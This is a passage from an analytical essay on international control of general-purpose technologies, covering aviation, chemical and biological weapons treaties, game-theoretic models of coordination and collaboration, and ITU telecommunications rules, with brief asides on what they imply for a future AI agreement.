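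Noel-Baker put much of the blame on lobbying by people with "air interests". *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, a history of Britain's naval and air pressure groups, is more cautious. It finds that the Air League gave the Air Ministry useful support against a bombing ban, but that neither of the two main leagues could claim to have directly influenced particular government decisions on disarmament.

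The Geneva disarmament conference is good evidence for the sceptics, because aviation's civilian value was a large part of why the attempt to restrict it failed. A limit on bombers seemed worthless without a limit on airliners, and the states that expected to gain most from airliners refused to limit them. The conference is weaker evidence that such a plan could never work, since it could not settle the Franco-German dispute and so would probably have failed to agree on tanks and artillery too.

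### From the Chicago Convention to the 1990 caps

The idea of international control of aviation revived during the Second World War. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) describes how the British Labour Party wanted a powerful international body to run post-war aviation, partly to stop American airlines from dominating it. Most American internationalists sided with their own government and industry, which wanted as little regulation as possible. At the Chicago conference of 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed common ownership of the main world routes but won too little support.

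The Chicago Convention left airlines in national hands and confirmed that each state controls its own airspace. It applies only to civil aircraft. Article 4 reflects some of the earlier fears, since each party promises not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the convention, but nobody inspects airliners to see whether they could carry bombs. The convention is still in force, with 193 parties, and counts as coordination under the definition used so far. The United Nations Charter asked members to hold air force units ready for joint action, but, as Zaidi notes, no UN air force was ever formed.

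States finally agreed on numerical limits for aircraft in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. Each bloc could keep 6,800 combat aircraft, 2,000 attack helicopters and 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties exchanged lists of their equipment and let inspectors visit their bases. The treaty did not limit airliners. By 1990 combat aircraft were too specialised for an airline to improvise, so negotiators could count bombers without regulating civil aviation, which their predecessors at Geneva had thought impossible.

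The treaty limited one military application of aviation in one region. It did not cover American aircraft in the United States or Soviet aircraft east of the Urals, and China was not a party. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. NATO members then suspended the treaty, so its ceilings no longer apply between Russia and NATO.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

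Civilian and military uses were even harder to separate in chemistry than in aviation, because many poisons are ordinary industrial materials. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine, also a weapon in that war, disinfects drinking water. A treaty banning every substance that had been used in warfare would have shut down much of the chemical industry.

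The negotiators therefore based the ban on a chemical's intended purpose. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion (unrelated to the term "general-purpose technologies"). Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

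Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in one step. A company can lawfully buy fifty tonnes of it for its ink factory, but a government that stores the same amount to make mustard gas already possesses a chemical weapon, even if it has not filled any shells.

The criterion also covers poisons that nobody had listed or invented when the treaty was written. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was on none of the treaty's lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added that family of agents to the lists the next year. The criterion can produce results that seem odd. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that governments may use riot control agents on civilians but not on enemy soldiers.

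An intention is hard to inspect, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules, which decide what firms must report and where inspectors go.

| Category | Examples | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | No state may hold more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Plants report from low thresholds (one tonne a year for most of the list); inspections start at ten times the threshold |
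| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year; inspections are possible above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Large producers report, and inspectors visit a sample |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and before the Covid-19 pandemic it made about 240 visits a year to industrial sites. Any party may also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory. No government used that right in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well it would work against a state that was hiding violations.

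Chemical companies helped write these rules. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and elsewhere advised the negotiators through the 1980s, and several governments held trial inspections at working plants. The firms obtained an annex on confidential information and a procedure called managed access, which lets a site's operators cover equipment or keep inspectors away from unrelated processes. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt from the reporting rules for ordinary organic chemicals. A Schedule 3 plant can receive at most two inspections a year, and each normally lasts no more than 24 hours.

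The firms also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the treaty, since it restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members. Before the US Senate voted in 1997, the American manufacturers' association estimated that failure to ratify could cost its members about $600 million a year in exports. Under the treaty, companies had to accept paperwork and occasional inspections, but they kept their markets and gave up no product they had planned to sell.

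The convention now has 193 parties, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles. There have been serious violations. Investigators found that Syria's government used sarin and chlorine after it joined in 2013. CNAS counts the ban as a success because most armies have given up a weapon with real military value, if only for forcing the enemy to fight in gas masks. That seems a fair judgement of what most states do, but it doesn't guarantee how the rest will behave.

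### The biological and genetic treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses the same kind of criterion. Its parties may not develop, produce or keep microbes or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention has no inspectorate and no list of facilities to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

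Governments began negotiating a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The draft would have required them to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits, whereas chemical manufacturers had negotiated the terms of their inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

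The technical objection had some substance. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a pathogen, and a small sample can become a large stock within days or weeks, so an inspector can learn much less from the quantity on site than at a nerve-agent plant. Supporters of the protocol answered that visits would still have made cheating harder. The convention remains in force with more than 180 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. A working group that took up compliance again in 2022 had not reached agreement by the end of 2024.

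The other two treaties deal with civilian biotechnology. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living genetically modified organisms. An exporter needs the importing government's consent before the first shipment of, for example, modified seed for planting. Modified grain for food or animal feed faces a lighter procedure, in which governments share information and may set their own import rules. The protocol bans no organism and lets each importing state decide, so it restricts trade more than it restricts biotechnology. It has more than 170 parties, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the biggest exporters of modified crops, have not joined.

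Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, prohibits altering a human genome with the aim of changing the genome of the patient's descendants. It allows other alterations only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes. A doctor may therefore edit a patient's blood cells to treat sickle-cell disease, but may not edit an embryo so that the child and its children avoid the disease. A Council of Europe committee reviewed the article in the early 2020s and saw no reason to amend it.

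Only about thirty European states have ratified the Oviedo Convention, and Britain, Germany, Russia, China and the United States are not among them. The convention did not apply to the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison under national law. The Oviedo rule shows that states can agree to give up a medical use of a general-purpose technology before it becomes established, but it does not show that the leading scientific powers will do so together.

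### Which versions of the claim survive

States have forbidden some uses of general-purpose technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention forbid uses of chemistry and biotechnology, and the Oviedo Convention forbids a civilian use of biotechnology. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France belong to both weapons conventions, so the major powers have all agreed to control such technologies, if control includes restrictions on use. Even if chemistry doesn't count as a general-purpose technology, these points still hold for biotechnology, which is on the economists' list.

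No agreement between states has ever banned a general-purpose technology outright. Germany in the early 1920s and Japan after 1945 were under such bans, but they are precedents only if bans on defeated countries count.

The narrower claim that the major powers have never jointly limited the development or possession of a general-purpose technology still holds in these nine cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to being a counterexample, because it caps each state's holdings of the deadliest agents and allows inspections of civilian factories. But it does not limit the size or capability of a country's chemical industry. A comparable treaty on AI would forbid particular harmful uses and require inspections of some developers, while leaving them free to build more capable models.

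It is less clear how much this pattern should count against a future agreement, because governments have rarely attempted international control. Nobody proposed an international cap on electricity or railways, so their freedom from control is weak evidence about whether states could have agreed on one. Among these nine technologies, aviation is the main case in which governments seriously discussed common control of the civilian technology itself. A sceptic can reply that the lack of other attempts is part of the evidence, since governments seldom propose to give up something they expect to need. That is plausible for technologies that were mainly useful, but harder to apply to one that governments also came to see as a danger to themselves. When they feared aircraft in the early 1930s, they at least drafted the treaty.

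## Coordination problems and collaboration problems between states

Governments have readily agreed on common rules for railways, electricity and civil aviation, but they have seldom agreed to restrict general-purpose technologies. One explanation from political science, which applies to any technology, is that every party has an incentive to keep some agreements once they exist, but an incentive to cheat on others.

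The political scientist Arthur Stein drew this distinction in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). He assumes that states pursue their own interests and answer to no higher authority. Much of what they do together needs no formal agreement. When one country sends disaster relief to another, for example, both get what they want without giving up any freedom to decide. States have a reason to bind themselves only if deciding separately could leave all of them worse off than deciding jointly, which can happen in two ways.

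### Two payoff matrices

States face what Stein calls a dilemma of common aversions when they want to avoid the same bad outcome but disagree about which outcome is best. Suppose states A and B need equipment that works across their border, but A's manufacturers already use standard 1 and B's use standard 2. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B adopts standard 1 | B adopts standard 2 |
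|---|---|---|
| **A adopts standard 1** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts standard 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

Each state's best choice depends on the other's. If B adopts standard 1, A gets 4 by matching it and nothing by refusing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. The states only need a rule for which equilibrium to expect, a solution Stein calls coordination. His example is two cars that reach a crossroads together. The rule could be that the Cadillac always goes before the Volkswagen, or that the car on the right goes first, so that each driver sometimes has to wait.

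In a dilemma of common interests, both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition, but each gains most by competing while the other holds back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory.

| | B holds back | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A competes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A does better by competing whatever state B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B competes. B faces the same choice, so both compete and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Stein calls the remedy for this problem collaboration.

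Suppose both states have adopted standard 1. B would have preferred standard 2, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 3 to 0. B would lose immediately, without A punishing it, which is why Stein calls such an agreement self-enforcing. B might still threaten to switch in the hope that A would follow. But the threat works only if A hears about it, so inspectors would have no secret cheating to find. Stein's book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) gives the example of air traffic control, where international rules require every control centre to have English speakers on duty. An airline whose pilots could not talk to the controllers would endanger its own aircraft.

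Under mutual restraint, by contrast, B gains by competing as long as A fails to notice or respond. The agreement therefore has to define cheating, make it observable and provide for monitoring. Stein cites the SALT agreements and the International Coffee Agreement, which had an elaborate system for enforcing each country's market share.

A coordination problem can also become a collaboration problem. Stein describes how some newer states found the radio band crowded and came to prefer mutual interference to staying off the air, so a convention was no longer enough to prevent interference.

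Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model for all cooperation. He compared the two games with more strategies, repeated play, more players and unequal power, and concluded that the institutions they produce differ in stability and adaptability. The matrices show why. If fifty states use standard 1, a state that leaves loses compatibility with all of them, so a large membership protects the agreement. It also makes a bad standard hard to replace, because no state wants to switch first. In a pact of restraint, each new member is another state that might cheat, so the others have more to monitor.

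### How soon others must discover cheating

States usually deal with one another for many years, so fear of later punishment can sustain restraint even when cheating would bring an immediate gain. In the matrix, the payoff from cheating on a partner that holds back (*T*) is 4, the payoff from mutual restraint (*R*) is 3 and the payoff from mutual competition (*P*) is 2. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It is low for a government that is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

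Suppose that cheating goes unseen for *k* periods, and that both states compete forever once it comes to light. A state that keeps the agreement gets *R* in every period, which is worth

*R* / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* in every period after that:

[*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when *R* ≥ *T* − δᵏ(*T* − *P*), which rearranges to

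δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The numerator is what a state gains per period by cheating undetected, and the denominator is what it loses per period once the other side responds. With the payoffs in the matrix, the fraction is 1/2. If the other side detects cheating after one period, restraint holds as long as δ is at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84.

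James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition in continuous time, so the delay need not be a whole number of periods. The delay includes the time needed to respond to cheating as well as to detect it. Under this condition, a government with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would keep the agreement if it expected others to react to cheating within about six and a half years.

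This condition may seem too lenient for a real arms agreement, partly because it assumes that punishment lasts forever, which is the harshest possible in this game. With a milder punishment, sustaining restraint would require more patience or faster detection. The condition also leaves out false alarms. If one side mistakenly concluded that the other was cheating, restraint would end permanently even though both had kept the agreement.

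Stein doubted that repeating the prisoner's dilemma would often lead states to cooperate. One of his reasons is that states can disappear, so their leaders have to think of the game as finite. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish cheating in that round, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But as Fearon points out, this reasoning depends on the players sharing knowledge of the final date. The chance that a state will disappear in any given year can instead be represented by a lower discount factor. Stein's other reason, which is harder to answer, is that he thought the stakes in international politics were typically so high that states would compete for fear of being exploited.

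### A larger prize for cheating

Suppose the payoff from cheating is 20 instead of 4. The fraction becomes 17/18, so the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.94 if others discover cheating after one period, and to about 0.986 if they take four periods. The government with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would now keep the agreement only if it expected others to react within about six and a half months, rather than six and a half years. People who describe AI as a race for a decisive advantage have payoffs like these in mind.

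The victim's payoff affects whether restraint is the right thing to agree on, even though it does not appear in the condition. If the victim still gets 1, the two states receive 21 between them when one cheats and only 6 when both hold back, so they would do better to let one state take the prize and share it with the other. Restraint gives the larger total only if cheating harms the victim severely, leaving it with a payoff below −14 in this example. Restraint may also be the best available deal when the states cannot share the prize or trust each other to do so.

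A large enough prize can also make punishment impossible. The condition assumes the victim can always respond by competing, which lowers the cheater's payoff to 2. If one successful act of cheating leaves the victim too weak to respond, the cheater keeps receiving 20, and no discount factor makes restraint worthwhile. Fearon gives the example of power-sharing after a civil war, where a faction that seizes the government can permanently weaken its opponents. In such cases, detection helps only if it comes early enough for the victim to act.

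### Power and the choice of standard

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, argued that theories like these pay too little attention to power. In the standards matrix, A has reason to fight for its own standard, because it gets 4 under that standard and 3 under B's. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1 in every period is worth 10 in total, whereas A loses at most 4 in a period without agreement.

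In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner wrote that disputes over communications were about where to settle on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Both matching outcomes in the standards matrix are on that frontier, and better information about the other side's behaviour cannot settle the choice between them. Krasner found that states' relative power settled the communications disputes, and that the rules changed when power shifted. He criticised other scholars for implying that clever institutional design mattered more than who held power.

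Stein's theory is compatible with Krasner's objection, since Stein used the phrase "coordination for the powerful" for a rule under which the same party always gets its preferred outcome. The objection does not affect the claim that the losing side will keep to a standard once everyone uses it, but it does mean that universal compliance is poor evidence that the terms were fair. A country with a small home market may adopt a larger neighbour's standard simply because it would lose more by holding out.

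Power can also prevent an agreement. Krasner found that states formed no regime for international radio broadcasting or satellite observation of the earth, two areas where power was unequal and governments disagreed about basic principles. A strong state that can already broadcast into a neighbour's territory or photograph it from orbit has little need for the neighbour's consent.

### Bargaining before enforcement

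Fearon argues that states face both coordination and collaboration problems, because almost any agreement could take many forms and states have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them. The prisoner's dilemma matrix leaves out this bargaining because it gives each state only one payoff for mutual restraint. In real missile negotiations, each side would prefer terms that let it keep more of its own missiles.

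In Fearon's model, two states hold out for rival versions of a deal until one gives way, and then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen version. Patience makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also makes each state more willing to wait for better terms, since those terms will benefit it for longer. In one example, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The average delay in the slowest equilibrium is then one year, but it would be two if leaders discounted by only 5 per cent.

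The model predicts these delays partly because it assumes the states can choose between only two deals. If they could offer any compromise, they might settle sooner, though Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no definite answer. But trade negotiators sometimes behave as the model predicts. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out.

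Fearon argues that disagreement over terms was a larger obstacle to an arms agreement in the 1950s than the problem of enforcement. Enforcement was also in dispute. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared they would spy, and American officials said they could not rely on an agreement without them. On the terms, John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He expected to get a better deal by waiting.

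Monitoring still affected which agreements were possible. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which each side could detect without visiting the other's territory. Satellites later let each superpower check the other's missile deployments, which made the first SALT agreement feasible. The negotiators then argued mainly about which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

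### Testing the prediction

If Stein's distinction explains the historical record, agreements about technology should be common where states face a coordination problem and rare where they face a collaboration problem. Aviation fits this prediction, since states failed to limit bombers at Geneva but agreed on common rules for civil flying at Chicago. But the Geneva talks failed partly because of the Franco-German dispute, which was a bargaining problem, and partly because states feared that others would cheat by converting airliners into bombers.

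Railways and electricity also pose coordination problems, but states do not always agree on common standards. Stein cites the shared railway gauge of Western Europe, yet Spain and Portugal built most of their lines to a wider gauge, and travellers still carry adapters for foreign sockets. Failing to agree does little harm in such cases, so governments have less reason to replace equipment that works at home.

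The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more serious exception. Each party could gain by secretly keeping weapons that the others had destroyed, yet nearly every state has joined. The repeated-game condition partly explains this. Gas gives little lasting advantage against an enemy that can reply in kind, which keeps *T* low, and inspections of chemical plants shorten the delay before others discover cheating. The condition also fits the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. So the theory seems better at explaining which agreements hold than at predicting how many states will sign them.

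Trade penalties can also change the structure of the game, as they did for ozone-depleting chemicals. Suppose a trade penalty of 1.5 falls on any state that competes while the other holds back. Its payoff drops from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if it also held back. Each state now prefers to keep the agreement if it expects the other to do so, even without the threat of future punishment. But mutual competition remains an equilibrium, so the states still have to persuade each other to join.

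The prediction is hard to test fairly because analysts can always look at the outcome and choose the payoff matrix that fits it. Fearon complains that the theory gives no guidance on what states prefer, although most of its conclusions depend on those preferences. A better method is to ask, before looking at the outcome, whether a state could gain by secretly breaking the rule while others kept it. A state could gain by secretly exceeding a limit on bombers, but not by departing from a shared railway gauge.

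Even with that method, a count of treaties may mislead. States rarely begin serious talks when they expect cheating to go undetected, so many collaboration problems never produce a negotiation to study. Fearon also cites George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that states agree to only as much cooperation as they can enforce. A treaty that everyone obeys may therefore require very little of its members.

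Fearon suggests studying whole issues over time and asking whether leaders believed that poor enforcement was preventing a valuable agreement. If they did, they should have been looking for ways to improve enforcement. Aviation passes this test because Britain's 1933 draft included a search for ways to supervise airlines, but electricity fails it because no government was looking for a way to police limits on it.

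## Telegraph, telephone and radio: rules that let the technology work

Telecommunications has had international rules for longer than almost any other modern technology. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which administers most of them, began as a telegraph union in 1865 and is the oldest specialised agency of the United Nations. The economists' list of 24 general-purpose technologies includes electricity but not the telegraph or radio, which grew out of it. Even so, most industries and armed forces came to depend on the telegraph and radio. Nearly all the rules help equipment work across borders. Governments also agreed to ban hostile propaganda broadcasts in 1936 and broadcasting stations on ships from 1959, but only the second ban had much effect.

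### The telegraph union of 1865

In the early years of the telegraph, many telegrams stopped at the border. A clerk wrote out the message and handed it to a colleague on the other side, who sent it again on the next country's network. Around 1850, neighbouring states began signing treaties to connect their lines, which left Europe with several overlapping sets of rules and prices.

Twenty European states replaced their earlier telegraph agreements with a single convention in Paris in 1865. They adopted the Morse instrument for international lines, agreed on uniform charges between any two countries and set prices in a common currency, the gold franc. They also gave everyone the right to send international telegrams and promised to keep messages secret. Most of these governments ran their own telegraphs, so they gained revenue from the extra traffic, and every new member gave existing members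 more places to reach.

Britain was absent because private companies ran its telegraphs. It joined in 1871, soon after nationalising them. The United States, where the companies stayed private, remained outside. The union could not govern American landlines or privately owned undersea cables, as Tworek and Müller note in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the history of communications policy. The cable companies charged prices that only large firms and the wealthy could afford. Reformers tried to lower these prices through the union and the British state, but the companies argued that cables were a natural monopoly and avoided regulation of anything beyond technical standards.

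The signatories gave up little control over what people sent. Each government could stop a private telegram that it thought dangerous to the state or contrary to law or morals, and could suspend the whole service as long as it notified the others. An 1884 convention made it an offence to damage undersea cables, but exempted countries at war. Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables within a day or so of entering the First World War.

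The union added rules for telephones in 1885, though few people made international calls until much later. Today its members use a shared system of country codes, such as 81 for Japan, and each government decides how to assign numbers under its code.

### Marconi and the 1906 convention

Radio created a new problem when Guglielmo Marconi's company, which supplied ships with both radio sets and operators, told the operators not to exchange messages with rival systems except in an emergency. This gave shipowners a good reason to buy from Marconi, because a ship with a German set would have fewer stations to talk to. According to a well-known story, a Marconi station refused a message that Prince Heinrich of Prussia tried to send to President Theodore Roosevelt from a German liner in 1902.

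Germany called a conference on the subject in 1903, where Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi, resisted a duty to connect. Three years later 27 states signed a radio convention in Berlin. Article 3 required coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system they used. Britain won a concession that let a government exempt some coast stations if it opened others to all traffic. Britain and Italy also declined to sign an additional agreement extending the duty to messages between ships. Governments brought those messages under the general duty at a conference in London in 1912, a few months after the *Titanic* sank.

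The 1906 convention was binding and overrode the business strategy of Marconi, the leading radio company. But it coordinated radio rather than controlling it, because it required Marconi's customers to communicate with more people and banned no use of radio. It also did not fully apply to the armed forces, since Article 21 let governments run naval and military stations as they wished, provided that these avoided disturbing other stations and gave priority to distress calls.

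### How states divide the spectrum

Two transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, so radio needs rules about who may use which frequencies. States agreed on the first general table of frequencies in Washington in 1927. The present table runs from 8.3 kilohertz to 3,000 gigahertz and divides the spectrum among about forty services, such as broadcasting, mobile telephones and aircraft navigation. The divisions can differ among three regions of the world. Where services share a band, some may be ranked as secondary, which means they must not interfere with the primary services and have no right to protection from interference by them.

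Governments revise the table at a World Radiocommunication Conference every three or four years. Before they open a band to a new use, such as a new generation of mobile phones, engineers carry out dozens of studies to check that the change will not harm existing users, according to the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy's *Weltfunkkonferenz nimmt sich der Probleme durch Satellitenkonstellationen an* (2023). Delegates then usually decide by consensus. The resulting allocation gives a band to a kind of service, and each government then assigns particular frequencies in that band to its own broadcasters, phone companies and other users.

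Satellites need more international paperwork, since their signals cover many countries at once. Most commercial systems go through these steps:

1. The company applies to a national regulator, because only governments can file with the ITU.
2. The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the planned orbits, frequencies and power levels, and the Bureau publishes them.
3. Other governments have four months to object that the new satellites could interfere with systems that they filed earlier. The applicant negotiates with each of them, and may have to change its frequencies or reduce its power.
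4. The government notifies the Bureau of the final details. If these conform to the rules, the Bureau records them in the Master International Frequency Register, and later arrivals must then protect the system from interference.
5. The operator has to start using the frequencies within seven years of the original filing, or the Bureau cancels the entry.

Large constellations have further deadlines. An operator that files for 1,000 satellites in January 2027 must have the first in use by January 2034, 100 in orbit by January 2036, 500 by January 2039 and all of them by January 2041. If it has only 60 at the 2036 deadline, its entry shrinks to 600 satellites.

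These deadlines exist because priority goes to whoever files first, which encourages governments to claim more than they need. Tonga filed for 16 orbital positions around 1990, kept a handful after other users protested, and rented some of them out. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. *Political Spectrum without Borders* (Lazanski, Murtazashvili and Krishnamurthy, 2025) credits the ITU with helping the internet grow, but argues that spectrum decisions also suffer from bureaucratic inertia and from governments and companies seeking private advantage.

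The regime bans some transmissions outright. For example, no one may transmit between 1,400 and 1,427 megahertz, because radio telescopes and weather instruments detect faint natural signals there. But this ban protects one use of the spectrum from another, and anyone who wants to transmit can use a different band.

### What governments remain free to do

Under Article 48 of the ITU's constitution, "Member States retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations." These stations must follow the rules on distress calls, interference and frequencies only "so far as possible", though the rules apply more fully when they carry public messages. Governments have cited Article 48 when the Bureau asked whether a satellite in the register was in use.

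Governments also have a good deal of freedom over civilian radio. They can let a station depart from the frequency table as long as it causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the table and claims no protection from interference by them. The ITU constitution keeps governments' old right to block private messages and suspend services. So a state can be an ITU member in good standing while censoring its citizens' calls, guiding missiles by radio or shutting down its mobile networks during an election.

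The ITU also has no means of punishing a member. Governments settle most interference disputes between themselves. If they can't, they can turn to the Radio Regulations Board, a group of 12 elected specialists. The Board also approves the procedures for applying the rules (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026). In 2023 Iran complained to the Board that Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, was operating in the country without a licence. The Board agreed that this broke the rules and asked the United States and Norway, which had made the ITU filings for the satellites, to act, but Iranians went on using smuggled terminals.

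Most members nevertheless follow the frequency table, because a government that ignores it exposes its own stations to interference. That incentive does much less to deter deliberate jamming. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) expresses concern about interference with satellite navigation, which endangers ships and aircraft. It calls for the ITU to give members more technical help, but not for a power to penalise offenders.

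### The 1936 convention on propaganda

By the mid-1930s governments had found that radio could reach a neighbour's citizens without passing a censor. In 1933 Nazi stations in Munich had urged Austrians to turn against their government, and Italy's Radio Bari was broadcasting in Arabic against British rule in the Middle East. The League of Nations responded with a convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace, which 28 states signed in Geneva in September 1936.

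The parties agreed to stop broadcasts from their territory that

- incited people in another party's territory to acts against its internal order or security;
- incited war against another party;
- were likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, to be false.

The parties also promised to correct false statements and to check the accuracy of news about international relations in a crisis. The rules covered private stations as well as government ones. Parties could take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or to the international court in The Hague.

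The convention came into force in April 1938 with Britain and France among its parties. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States stayed out, and the Soviet Union signed but did not ratify until the 1980s. The convention had no visible effect on the propaganda of the next few years. Britain had started an Arabic service in January 1938 to answer Radio Bari, and once war began all the main belligerents broadcast to enemy populations. In 1954 the UN General Assembly tried and failed to revive the convention and add a ban on jamming. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia withdrew in the 1980s, after several Soviet-bloc states had joined.

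### The ban on broadcasting from ships

Governments did manage to suppress some stations, which mostly played pop music. From 1958 entrepreneurs anchored ships just outside the territorial waters of Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain and broadcast to listeners on land, where the state controlled radio. They paid no licence fees, often ignored copyright and used frequencies that belonged to others. In 1959 ITU members prohibited broadcasting stations on ships and aircraft outside national territory.

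That rule did little by itself, because many of the ships flew the flags of states with no interest in enforcing it. A 1965 agreement of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, used a better method. The states that joined it agreed to punish their own nationals, and anyone on their territory, for supplying a station, repairing its equipment, making its programmes or buying its advertising. This let governments cut off a ship's fuel and income without boarding it.

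Britain passed the necessary law in 1967, and most of the stations off its coast closed that August. Radio Caroline continued with supplies from the Netherlands, which did not pass its own law until 1974, and broadcast intermittently until 1990. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went further and allowed any state that could receive an unauthorised broadcast from the high seas to arrest those responsible. Some stations still continued, including Arutz Sheva, a station of the Israeli settler movement, which broadcast from a ship off Israel until 2003.

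### Why the ban on ships did better

Anyone with a receiver could hear both propaganda and pirate radio, so undetected cheating does not explain the difference. The rule on ships was far easier to apply than the rule on propaganda. A court can establish where a transmitter is, but governments in 1938 would have had to agree on whether a news report was false and whether the broadcaster should have known. An arbitrator's ruling would also have come long after the broadcast had influenced its listeners.

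What governments had to give up probably mattered more. A state that stopped broadcasting propaganda while its rivals continued would have lost influence abroad. But few governments wanted pirate stations, which took listeners from the national broadcaster and paid the treasury nothing. The BBC also provided a substitute on land six weeks after the British law took effect, when it launched Radio 1, a pop station that hired several of the pirates' presenters.

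American broadcasts to Cuba support this explanation. In the 2000s the United States used aircraft to transmit TV Martí, a government channel aimed at Cuban viewers. The 2007 radio conference concluded that a station on an aircraft transmitting only to another country, without its consent, did not conform to the rules, but the flights continued for several years. The same rules that had helped close Radio Caroline did not stop a powerful government from broadcasting into another country from outside its territory.

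### Broadcasting without a regime

Stephen Krasner argued that states created regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications because no country could get what it wanted there alone. He found no regime for cross-border broadcasting, where the United States defended a free flow of information and the Soviet Union held that a state could decide what foreigners sent to its people. Each could also act on its view without the other's cooperation. American-funded stations broadcast into Eastern Europe on short wave, and Soviet transmitters jammed many of them. In 1982, the UN General Assembly voted 107 to 13 that a state planning satellite television for another country should first reach an agreement with it. The United States voted against the resolution, which was not binding.

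Krasner's finding has one partial exception. Under the ITU's rules, broadcasters outside the shortwave bands should in principle use no more power than they need for a good national service. This discourages stations from using high power to cover a neighbouring country, but short wave, the main medium for long-distance propaganda, has no comparable limit.

The spectrum rules also changed as power shifted. Newly independent states feared that by the time they could launch satellites, rich countries would have filed for all the good positions. They had enough votes at ITU conferences to demand changes, and in 1977 and 1988 they obtained plans that reserved positions for individual countries in some bands. Positions in most other bands are still first come, first served.

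Tworek and Müller similarly find that, from the post to satellites, agreements on technical standards succeeded and lasted, while attempts to regulate content or users mostly did not. They also warn against treating the standards as neutral. In the 1940s Britain and the United States fought over who would dominate world communications, and both presented their positions as technical. The ban on broadcasting from ships is an exception to the pattern, though it too restricted the transmitter's location rather than what people said on air.

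### The 2026 conference in Doha

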